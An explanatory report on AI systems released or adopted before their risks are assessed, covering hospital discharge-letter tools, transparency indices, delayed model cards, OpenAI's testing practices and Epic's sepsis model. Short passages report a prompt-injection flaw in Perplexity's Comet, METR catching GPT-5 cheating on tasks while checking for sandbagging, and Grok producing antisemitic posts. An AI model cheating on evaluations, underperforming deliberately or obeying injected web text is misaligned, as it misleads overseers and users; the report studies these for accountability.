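# AI systems released before their risks are assessed: trustworthiness, assurance and accountability

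## How AI systems reach users and where risk assessment should come in

Most artificial intelligence (AI) products pass through several organisations before anyone uses them. One company trains a model, a second builds software around it, and a third buys the software for its staff. Somebody could work out what harm the product might do at each handover, but the checks are often partial or come after people have begun to rely on the product. When something goes wrong, each organisation can blame another.

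An AI model is a trained network, and an AI system is the product that a company builds around one or more models by adding instructions, data, tools and a user interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task.

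### One system, from training to use

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, a short letter to the patient's family doctor that gives the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up plan. These letters take time to write, and software can now draft them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital with about 1,300 beds.

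OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, on data that ends in October 2023. Epic Systems, an American firm that sells electronic health record software, built a drafting tool on GPT-4o. The tool collects a patient's clinical notes and problem list in date order, adds a prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and sends everything to GPT-4o, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service. Laboratory results, scans and vital signs reach the model only where someone has mentioned them in a note. The hospital uses the tool inside Epic's software, where it keeps its records. Its doctors must review and edit the model's draft.

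| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the model's developer | How it trained the model, and the results of its own tests | The model | The hospital's notes and drafts |
| Epic, the software firm | The full prompt, and which notes the tool sends | The prompt and the choice of model | The training data, beyond what OpenAI discloses; this hospital's patient data |
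| The hospital | Its patients, departments and working habits | Whether to use the tool, and its own rules for checking drafts | How OpenAI trained the model; much of the detail behind the prompt |
| The doctor | The patient, and whatever part of the record he or she has read | The text of the draft | What the model left out, short of rereading the notes |

The hospital's researchers could not try a different model, because Epic selects and maintains the model, and they could not publish the prompt, because it is Epic's property. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this kind of non-disclosure along the chain mostly to commercial confidentiality. Prompts are especially hard to see in full, because any organisation in the chain can add its own and, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, each one sees only its own additions.

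For the study, the hospital in Groningen turned off human review of inputs and outputs by outside companies and shared no identifiable patient data with Epic or OpenAI. Patients have good reason to want this privacy, but it also means that neither company is likely to notice a bad letter unless someone at the hospital reports it.

Researchers call a sequence like this an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a definition in which several actors contribute to the technology's production, deployment, use and functionality. No single actor controls the whole chain, so a downstream firm that has to explain an output, for instance, must build its explanation on whatever the firms above it supply. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that such explanations become less reliable as they pass down the chain.

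Law and policy often distinguish between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Epic is the provider of the drafting tool and the hospital is its deployer, while OpenAI supplies the underlying model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, under the European Union's AI Act, a downstream organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system then counts as its provider. Some hospitals also build their own tools, so the developer and the user are largely the same organisation. Chelsea and Westminster, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in London, developed a discharge tool around a large language model and has used it since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026).

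### Hazard, risk and assurance

In a trial of another AI tool, which summarises patients' charts, the software described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that this error could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. Such an error is a hazard, which Bengio and colleagues define as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

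For a discharge letter, the probability is roughly a product of three things:

P(harm) = P(error in the draft) × P(doctor misses the error) × P(a missed error leads to harm)

A software firm can estimate its tool's error rate on test cases, but how often doctors miss those errors depends on the hospital, its workload and how used to the tool its doctors have become. The consequences of a missed error may appear only weeks later, when the patient sees their family doctor.

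Mehri and colleagues measured only the quality of the drafts. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by the tool, without knowing which was which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the tool's version in 85.3%. Twenty of the tool's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those lacked the clinical course, the main thing a discharge summary should convey. The reviewers found no invented information, but they did not have the full patient record, so they would have struggled to catch an error such as "severe" for "moderate" unless the doctor's version contradicted it. The researchers had also disabled editing to judge the model's text alone, so the study did not measure how many gaps a busy doctor would leave uncorrected.

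Risk assessment means working out which harms a system could cause, how likely and severe they are, and whether that risk is acceptable. The last step is a judgement that no test can settle. Assurance is the separate task of gathering evidence that a system meets stated requirements and presenting it so that other people can justifiably rely on the system. A hospital could satisfy itself that a tool is safe enough without giving anyone else assurance. The chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, whose members receive these letters, asked for that assurance when she told Digital Health News that the college wanted an "independent and unbiased clinical safety evaluation", published in full, before such tools spread further.

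### Where an assessment could come

Before training, a developer can still choose the data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. But an assessment this early has to be based on forecasts, and developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from a training run.

A company may use a finished model internally before releasing it. Leading developers have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell, and Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies use them. Assessment before internal use matters because staff can give a model access to code and company systems months before the public hears of it.

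The assessment before release gets the most attention. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models at this stage because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to "trusted partners", which left time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). Because such tests evaluate the model itself, they provide little evidence of whether a particular firm's prompt produces good discharge letters in Dutch.

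That question falls to the software firm and then to the buyer. A presentation on the website of BCS, the British professional body for computing, advises family doctors' practices on adopting an AI scribe, a tool that writes up consultations. Before adopting one, a practice should check the supplier and the product's registration as a medical device, complete a data protection assessment and the NHS's clinical safety documents, and consider a pilot. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which covers the same kind of tool, leaves responsibility for safe deployment with the NHS organisation that uses it. Groningen made its assessment at about this point, activating the tool only for the study before any doctor used it in routine care.

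AI systems should be assessed again when they are updated. At Chelsea and Westminster, staff audit summaries after patients have gone home and use the results to refine the tool, according to the April 2026 minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), a panel that includes doctors' and patients' organisations. After each refinement, the tool is no longer the version that earlier audits examined. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life for this sort of reason, with different tests for model developers and deployers.

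### Why release can come first

Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and safety in which a company that delays a model for more tests risks losing market share to a less careful rival. Governments that treat AI as a strategic industry face a similar trade-off when they compete with each other. These incentives alone do not establish how much testing any company has skipped.

Updates make it unclear when an assessment is due. The Groningen figures describe GPT-4o in April 2025, with one prompt and fixed settings. If Epic changes the model or the prompt, the hospital has a different product under the same name, and the old figures may no longer hold. People can also start using a tool differently. The British medicines regulator ran an exercise on this problem with makers of AI health products, including TORTUS, whose software listens to consultations. According to the *AI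 Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the exercise covered how new functions, integration with other software and real-world use can move a product outside its original purpose and legal class.

A general-purpose model may have no single purpose from which to start a risk assessment. The maker of an infusion pump knows what the pump is for and can test it for that use. GPT-4o drafts discharge letters, but it also writes code and answers homework questions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this variety makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every kind of failure. Regulators also have trouble classifying such products. Mehri and colleagues state that the Groningen tool does not qualify as a medical device under European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis. NHS England treats the Chelsea and Westminster tool, which does nearly the same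 job, as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. A British Medical Association representative on the NHS panel doubted that a generic language model was suitable for clinical letters at all.

The people who decide to release a system also tend not to be the ones harmed when it fails. Chelsea and Westminster reports a 30–40% time saving from its tool, which benefits the hospital and its doctors. If a letter omits the follow-up plan, the consequences fall on the patient and on the family doctor, who has to find out what the plan was. Economists call this an externality. Companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability law could make them pay for some of the harm, but how well it does so for general-purpose AI is unclear.

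### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. "Acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", they write, while "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". Rules based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, are their example of rules that may become outdated. Some governance schemes use a training compute threshold to decide which models need extra precautions. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computation when people run them, which such a threshold does not count.

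The same dilemma arises within a single hospital. The Royal College of General Practitioners wants the evidence before discharge tools spread. On the NHS panel, a member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, replied in effect that waiting also has risks, because doctors may turn to AI tools outside NHS control. Both points are sound, but some of the evidence cannot exist yet. The panel heard that NHS England could not finalise its data protection assessment until the product reached the pilot stage. A small, closely watched pilot seems the most sensible compromise, because it produces evidence while exposing few patients.

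The second term is the "evaluation gap". Bengio and colleagues write that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". A system that does well in tests may turn out to be less helpful at work, or more dangerous. As an example of the danger, they cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The gap has several causes, from flawed tests to uses that nobody foresaw, and it makes the dilemma worse. If tests predicted harm well, a government or a hospital could get its evidence before release and would not have to choose between guessing and waiting. Because they do not, some of the evidence comes only from use, when people are already exposed to the risk.

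Governments and research funders now name trustworthy and secure AI as a priority. In February 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) published its *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*. The OECD's policy database entry, *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), lists it as the first dedicated AI strategy from Britain's largest public research funder. The framework's foreword commits UKRI to helping make AI "safe, secure, responsible and trustworthy", and "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priority areas. In that area, UKRI wants to see "validated, assured systems operating in regulated sectors" by 2031, with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also aims for a "trustworthy, reliable and secure" AI ecosystem, and puts risk assessment first among its research topics. Chelsea and Westminster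 had already been using the discharge tool for about six months when UKRI set its 2031 target.

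## Evidence that developers release models before their risks are understood

Critics who say a company released a model too early may mean that nobody assessed the model's risks, that the company assessed them but kept the results private, or that its assessment was too weak to rely on. These claims are often conflated, but each calls for a different remedy. A law requiring companies to test their models would change little at a company that already tests but does not publish the results, and a requirement to publish would not improve a weak test.

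Outsiders rarely see a developer test a model, so they have to infer what testing was done from the documents the developer publishes. If a document is missing, the developer may not have run the test, or may have run it without publishing the results. Researchers have counted published documents across many companies, while journalists and campaigners have followed a few releases more closely.

### Safety benchmarks in the AI Index

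A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the benchmark results that developers reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported capability results. Across nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), they reported 36 of the 63 possible results.

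A second table covers nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and related properties. BBQ, for example, measures social bias, and StrongREJECT measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try to trick it. Developers had reported results for five of the table's 63 cells. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks.

Stanford HAI cautions that the empty cells do not necessarily mean that companies ignore these risks. Companies also run internal evaluations and attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), but they rarely publish this work in a form that allows models to be compared. A developer could therefore publish detailed results from its own safety tests and still have an empty column. Part of the gap is also reasonable because fairness depends on context, and a measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless for a diagnostic one.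 This reason applies less to StrongREJECT, which tests refusals and could be used on almost any chatbot.

The two tables are good evidence that developers publish few comparable safety results, but they cannot show whether a developer skipped an assessment or how good its private tests were.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can run on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the rest by discussion, and the companies could challenge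 their scores before publication.

The index measures openness, not safety. A company earns points for disclosing its water use or organisation chart, and only five of the 100 indicators deal directly with the model's risks and tests of them. The averages for the three editions also come from different methods.

| Edition | Average score | Developers | Indicators | Where the information came from |
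|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | Developers submitted reports |
| 2025 | 40 | 13 | A revised 100, with 9 unchanged | Seven developers submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which required companies to write reports. Each company disclosed information it had previously withheld on an average of 16.6 indicators.

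The 18-point drop in 2025 is a poor measure of how much more secretive the industry became in a year. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators and reworked another 36, often to make them stricter. For example, developers used to earn a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do, but now they must disclose which capabilities they deliberately trained for. Several companies, including Anthropic, also declined or failed to submit a report, and companies that write their own tend to score higher.

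Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy its model used in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Stricter marking probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Amazon's score fell by only two points under the same new rules.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits. A company may therefore have risk test results that it would prefer not to share.

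The indicator for risk tests gives a company the point only if it ran the tests and published the results on time. Google missed the point for Gemini 2.5, although it says it tested the model before release. OpenAI earned the point for o3, although people who tested that model complained that they had only days to do it. The count of four in 13 is therefore strong evidence about publication but weak evidence about whether, or how thoroughly, companies tested.

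Readers often cannot check the published results. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, and a model trained on those questions can score highly without having the skill being tested.

### The AI Agent Index

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, with limited human supervision. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers gave ample information about their agents' capabilities but little about safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents available at the end of 2025. The researchers chose agents that attracted many searches or came from large or prominent companies, so the results may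 not hold for small products.

Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from internal safety tests. They found documented outside testing for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Developers publish capability benchmark results for only nine.

The researchers read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and wrote to the companies, but did not test the agents. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They recorded "none found" where a search turned up nothing, and "none" where they could confirm that something did not exist. Most of the gaps are therefore in what the companies have made public. For example, HubSpot, an American software company, had its Breeze agents undergo a penetration test, in which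 specialists try to break into a system, but published neither the method nor the results.

This index does not count tests of the underlying model. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish at least some safety results, so an agent built on a well-tested model can still have a blank entry. The rule seems right for measuring the risks users face, because a model with a browser and access to someone's accounts can do damage that a test of the model alone would miss. The Groningen hospital had the same problem with its discharge letters, since OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o could not cover Epic's prompt.

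In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a malicious web page acts as a command to the agent. Perplexity has published research on how to prevent such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. The flaws suggest that any tests Perplexity ran were inadequate or that it launched Comet with a known weakness, which could not be inferred from the missing evaluation alone.

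### Late and missing safety documents

When developers release a model, they usually publish a model card or system card, which describes how they built and tested it. Google did not publish one when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, recounts Google's response in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the model an "experimental" release. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported the missing card, and a Google spokesperson told the magazine that the company had tested the model internally before release.

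Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. The card did not mention outside testers. An updated version on 28 April mentioned them but did not name them, and Google had published a longer report by late June.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges to assess the risks of the most capable models before deploying them, report the results publicly and explain any role that governments play in the tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking these commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's reply that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through "rigorous safety checks", some of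 them by the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The disagreement is partly about when a model counts as deployed. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. That seems the better rule, because a free product exposes users to the same risks whether or not the company labels it experimental.

PauseAI concludes that Google violated the commitments, and its timeline supports that conclusion on public reporting. The timeline does not contradict Google's statement that it ran the tests before release, so this is a case of late publication. The short model card also gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests.

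Other companies have also decided for themselves which releases need a report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", meaning that OpenAI already had more capable ones. Google told Fortune that it would publish its fuller reports "once per model family". One critic pointed out that this could leave out specialised versions, which may behave quite differently from the model Google tested. A weaker or derivative model may well need a shorter assessment, but without a report, readers cannot tell whether the company did one.

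xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 with no system card. The card was still missing on 17 July 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to it. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", as Futurism reported. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could confirm that the document did not exist. According to the technology site KnowTechie, xAI's position was that it had run "dangerous capability evaluations", though it had not released the results.

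If xAI's account is right, it assessed Grok 4 privately, as Google did with Gemini. Unlike Google, xAI had published nothing and named no outside tester who could vouch for its work. Grok 4 is therefore closer than Gemini to a case in which nobody assessed the risks, but the missing model card doesn't prove that nobody did.

Earlier that month, xAI had updated the Grok chatbot on the social network X and relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, Grok then produced antisemitic text and praise for Adolf Hitler. xAI removed the posts, temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies and described the episode as a failure of content controls. The public evidence does not show whether xAI did not test the update for hate speech, tested it but missed the problem, or accepted the risk. Any of these would be a poor way to release an update to a large audience.

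### Less time for testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (11 April 2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests before its release in 2023. Testers had only days for o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of them described the work as less thorough and under-resourced. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

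OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could fine-tune, or retrain, a model for a purpose such as making biological weapons. These tests need special data and outside experts, and the newspaper's sources also complained that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. They said, too, that testers worked on intermediate versions of models, which OpenAI went on changing before release.

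OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones, and that no standard requires companies to run fine-tuning tests.

Everyone agrees that OpenAI tested its models, but the complaint is that it tested them badly. The reduction in testing time is only moderate evidence of this, because a computer can run in a day what once took people weeks, and six months of the wrong tests would not be much use. The fine-tuning complaint is stronger because it concerns a specific danger that OpenAI had promised to check for and, by this account, had not checked for in its newest models. Both complaints come largely from a handful of unnamed insiders, who were well placed to know but may not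 represent everyone who worked on the tests.

### More cautious releases

OpenAI did run fine-tuning tests later in 2025, on gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download and alter this model, so the company cannot withdraw it if a danger is found later. OpenAI first confirmed that the unaltered model stayed below its thresholds for high capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Its staff then simulated an attacker by retraining the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. An internal safety group reviewed the results. OpenAI also published an account of the tests, which addresses at least part of the complaint in the Financial Times.

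Outside testers have sometimes had access before release as well. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, evaluated GPT-5 before its launch in August 2025. A model might deliberately underperform in such tests and so appear safer than it is. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its staff used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although they also caught the model cheating on many tasks. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The evaluation dealt with one risk, a catastrophic loss of human control over AI, and METR expects that keeping the method useful as models improve will take considerable work.

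A developer can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A restricted release is evidence of caution and weakens the claim that competition always forces companies to launch as widely as they can. It does not show that the developer's tests were adequate, since a developer might restrict a model because it is unsure what the model could do.

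A few releases, careful or careless, cannot show what developers usually do. Reporters also have more reason to write about a missing safety report than about one published on time.

A cautious release can still be open to criticism. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to rate dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but it called its approach "precautionary" and limited some advanced capabilities to vetted users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

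Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, which calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. The allegation mattered legally because a Californian law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with a high cyber rating can also work independently for long periods, and its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who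 had read the same documents, disagreed that they were ambiguous.

OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and published a system card, so the argument is about whether the assessment was good enough. Critics get some support from OpenAI itself, which said that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work independently and that it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but it does mean that OpenAI released the model without a reliable measure of the one ability that, by its own reading of the rules, decided whether the extra safeguards were necessary.

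## Evidence that organisations use AI before assessing it

A hospital, bank or tax office that adopts an AI system must assess it too, because the developer's tests cannot cover that organisation's patients, customers or taxpayers. Outsiders usually know even less about these assessments than about developers' tests, since few of these organisations publish anything like a model card. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, auditors who can demand internal documents, and records of problems after deployment.

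### Surveys of businesses and hospitals

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025, across many industries and regions but not in China. The share whose organisations had no policy on responsible AI (practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and accountable) fell from 24% to 11%. The average maturity of these practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. At level 2 an organisation is still integrating the practices into its work, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place.

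Neither figure shows how many organisations assessed a system before using it, because companies may ignore their policies or test carefully without having one. The survey's questions about particular risks give slightly more direct evidence. For inaccuracy, 74% of respondents considered the risk relevant and 71% were working to reduce it. For unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%, so a sizeable group recognised the risk but were not working to reduce it.

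The share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, while the share that rated it as "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%. Only 8% of organisations reported an incident in either year, so these ratings may come from a small group. The ratings may also have fallen because organisations had learned from experience how hard incidents are to handle, and so judged their responses better.

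Self-reports like these can mislead. Senior managers don't always know which AI tools their staff use, and they have reason to present their company as responsible. Respondents may also mean different things by "policy", from a page of principles to a detailed procedure. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

A study in the journal Health Affairs used a more specific question from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to MedTech Dive, about 65% of American hospitals had predictive models, some of them AI, built into their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that only 44% had checked for bias in the same way. These figures are also self-reported, but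 hospitals can less easily exaggerate their answer to "did you run this test?" than to "how good is your response?" The figures don't show whether hospitals tested the models before using them. A hospital that first tested a model a year after switching it on could presumably count among the 61%.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI medical devices it has cleared and of the devices that manufacturers have recalled. A recall can mean withdrawing a product or correcting it where it is. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the two lists in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices (6.3%), in a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls.

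Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices. About 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, and a few devices had many recalls each.

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but not to run a new trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out that the older product may itself have had little testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. The three devices in the title are those that researchers had tested for their effect on patients' health, which is a much more demanding standard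 than accuracy.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. They counted tests on past patient data as validation, so these devices had no publicly reported test even on past data. Some manufacturers may have run tests without reporting them. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but did not offer different ones.

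A later study makes the link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical device, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

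Hardware is one likely reason for the recalls, since a scanner can fail in ways unrelated to its AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone.

Missing validation looks like a warning sign, but the evidence that it causes recalls is modest. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm, because they happen only after someone notices a fault, and doctors may not trace errors back to the device that made them.

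### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, kills many hospital patients. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic, which also made Groningen's discharge tool, released a model to predict sepsis. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

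Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that in 2021 the university's researchers tested the model on patients at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

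The model, which had an AUC of 0.63, missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays that involved it (67%), according to a summary of the study by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It produced alerts for 18% of all 38,455 stays, or roughly 6,900. At most 843 of those alerts, about 12%, were correct.

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic trained its model to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The researchers used a definition closer to American public health officials' and ignored any alert that came after a doctor had intervened. Their test was fairer, because an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment. A follow-up study supported this criticism. The University of Michigan (2024) reported that its researchers suspected that some of the data behind the score reflected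 doctors' existing concerns. For example, the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who prescribes them already suspects an infection.

The model was also less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the AUC in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not assume that it would get the accuracy Epic reported, although that accuracy was achievable.

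In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work on the new version had begun in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The Michigan study appeared that June, so it cannot have been the original reason for the change.

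Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four large American health systems, using data from about 227,000 hospital visits. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Test | Version | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | First | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| University of Michigan, one hospital | First | 0.63 | 12% |
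| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Epic's own figures, three sites | Second | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The second version performed better at every site, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's figures, but most alerts were still false alarms. The right threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

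By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, though no one had yet published an independent test of it across several health systems. Some may have tested it privately. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study. They may have found it worked well enough on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

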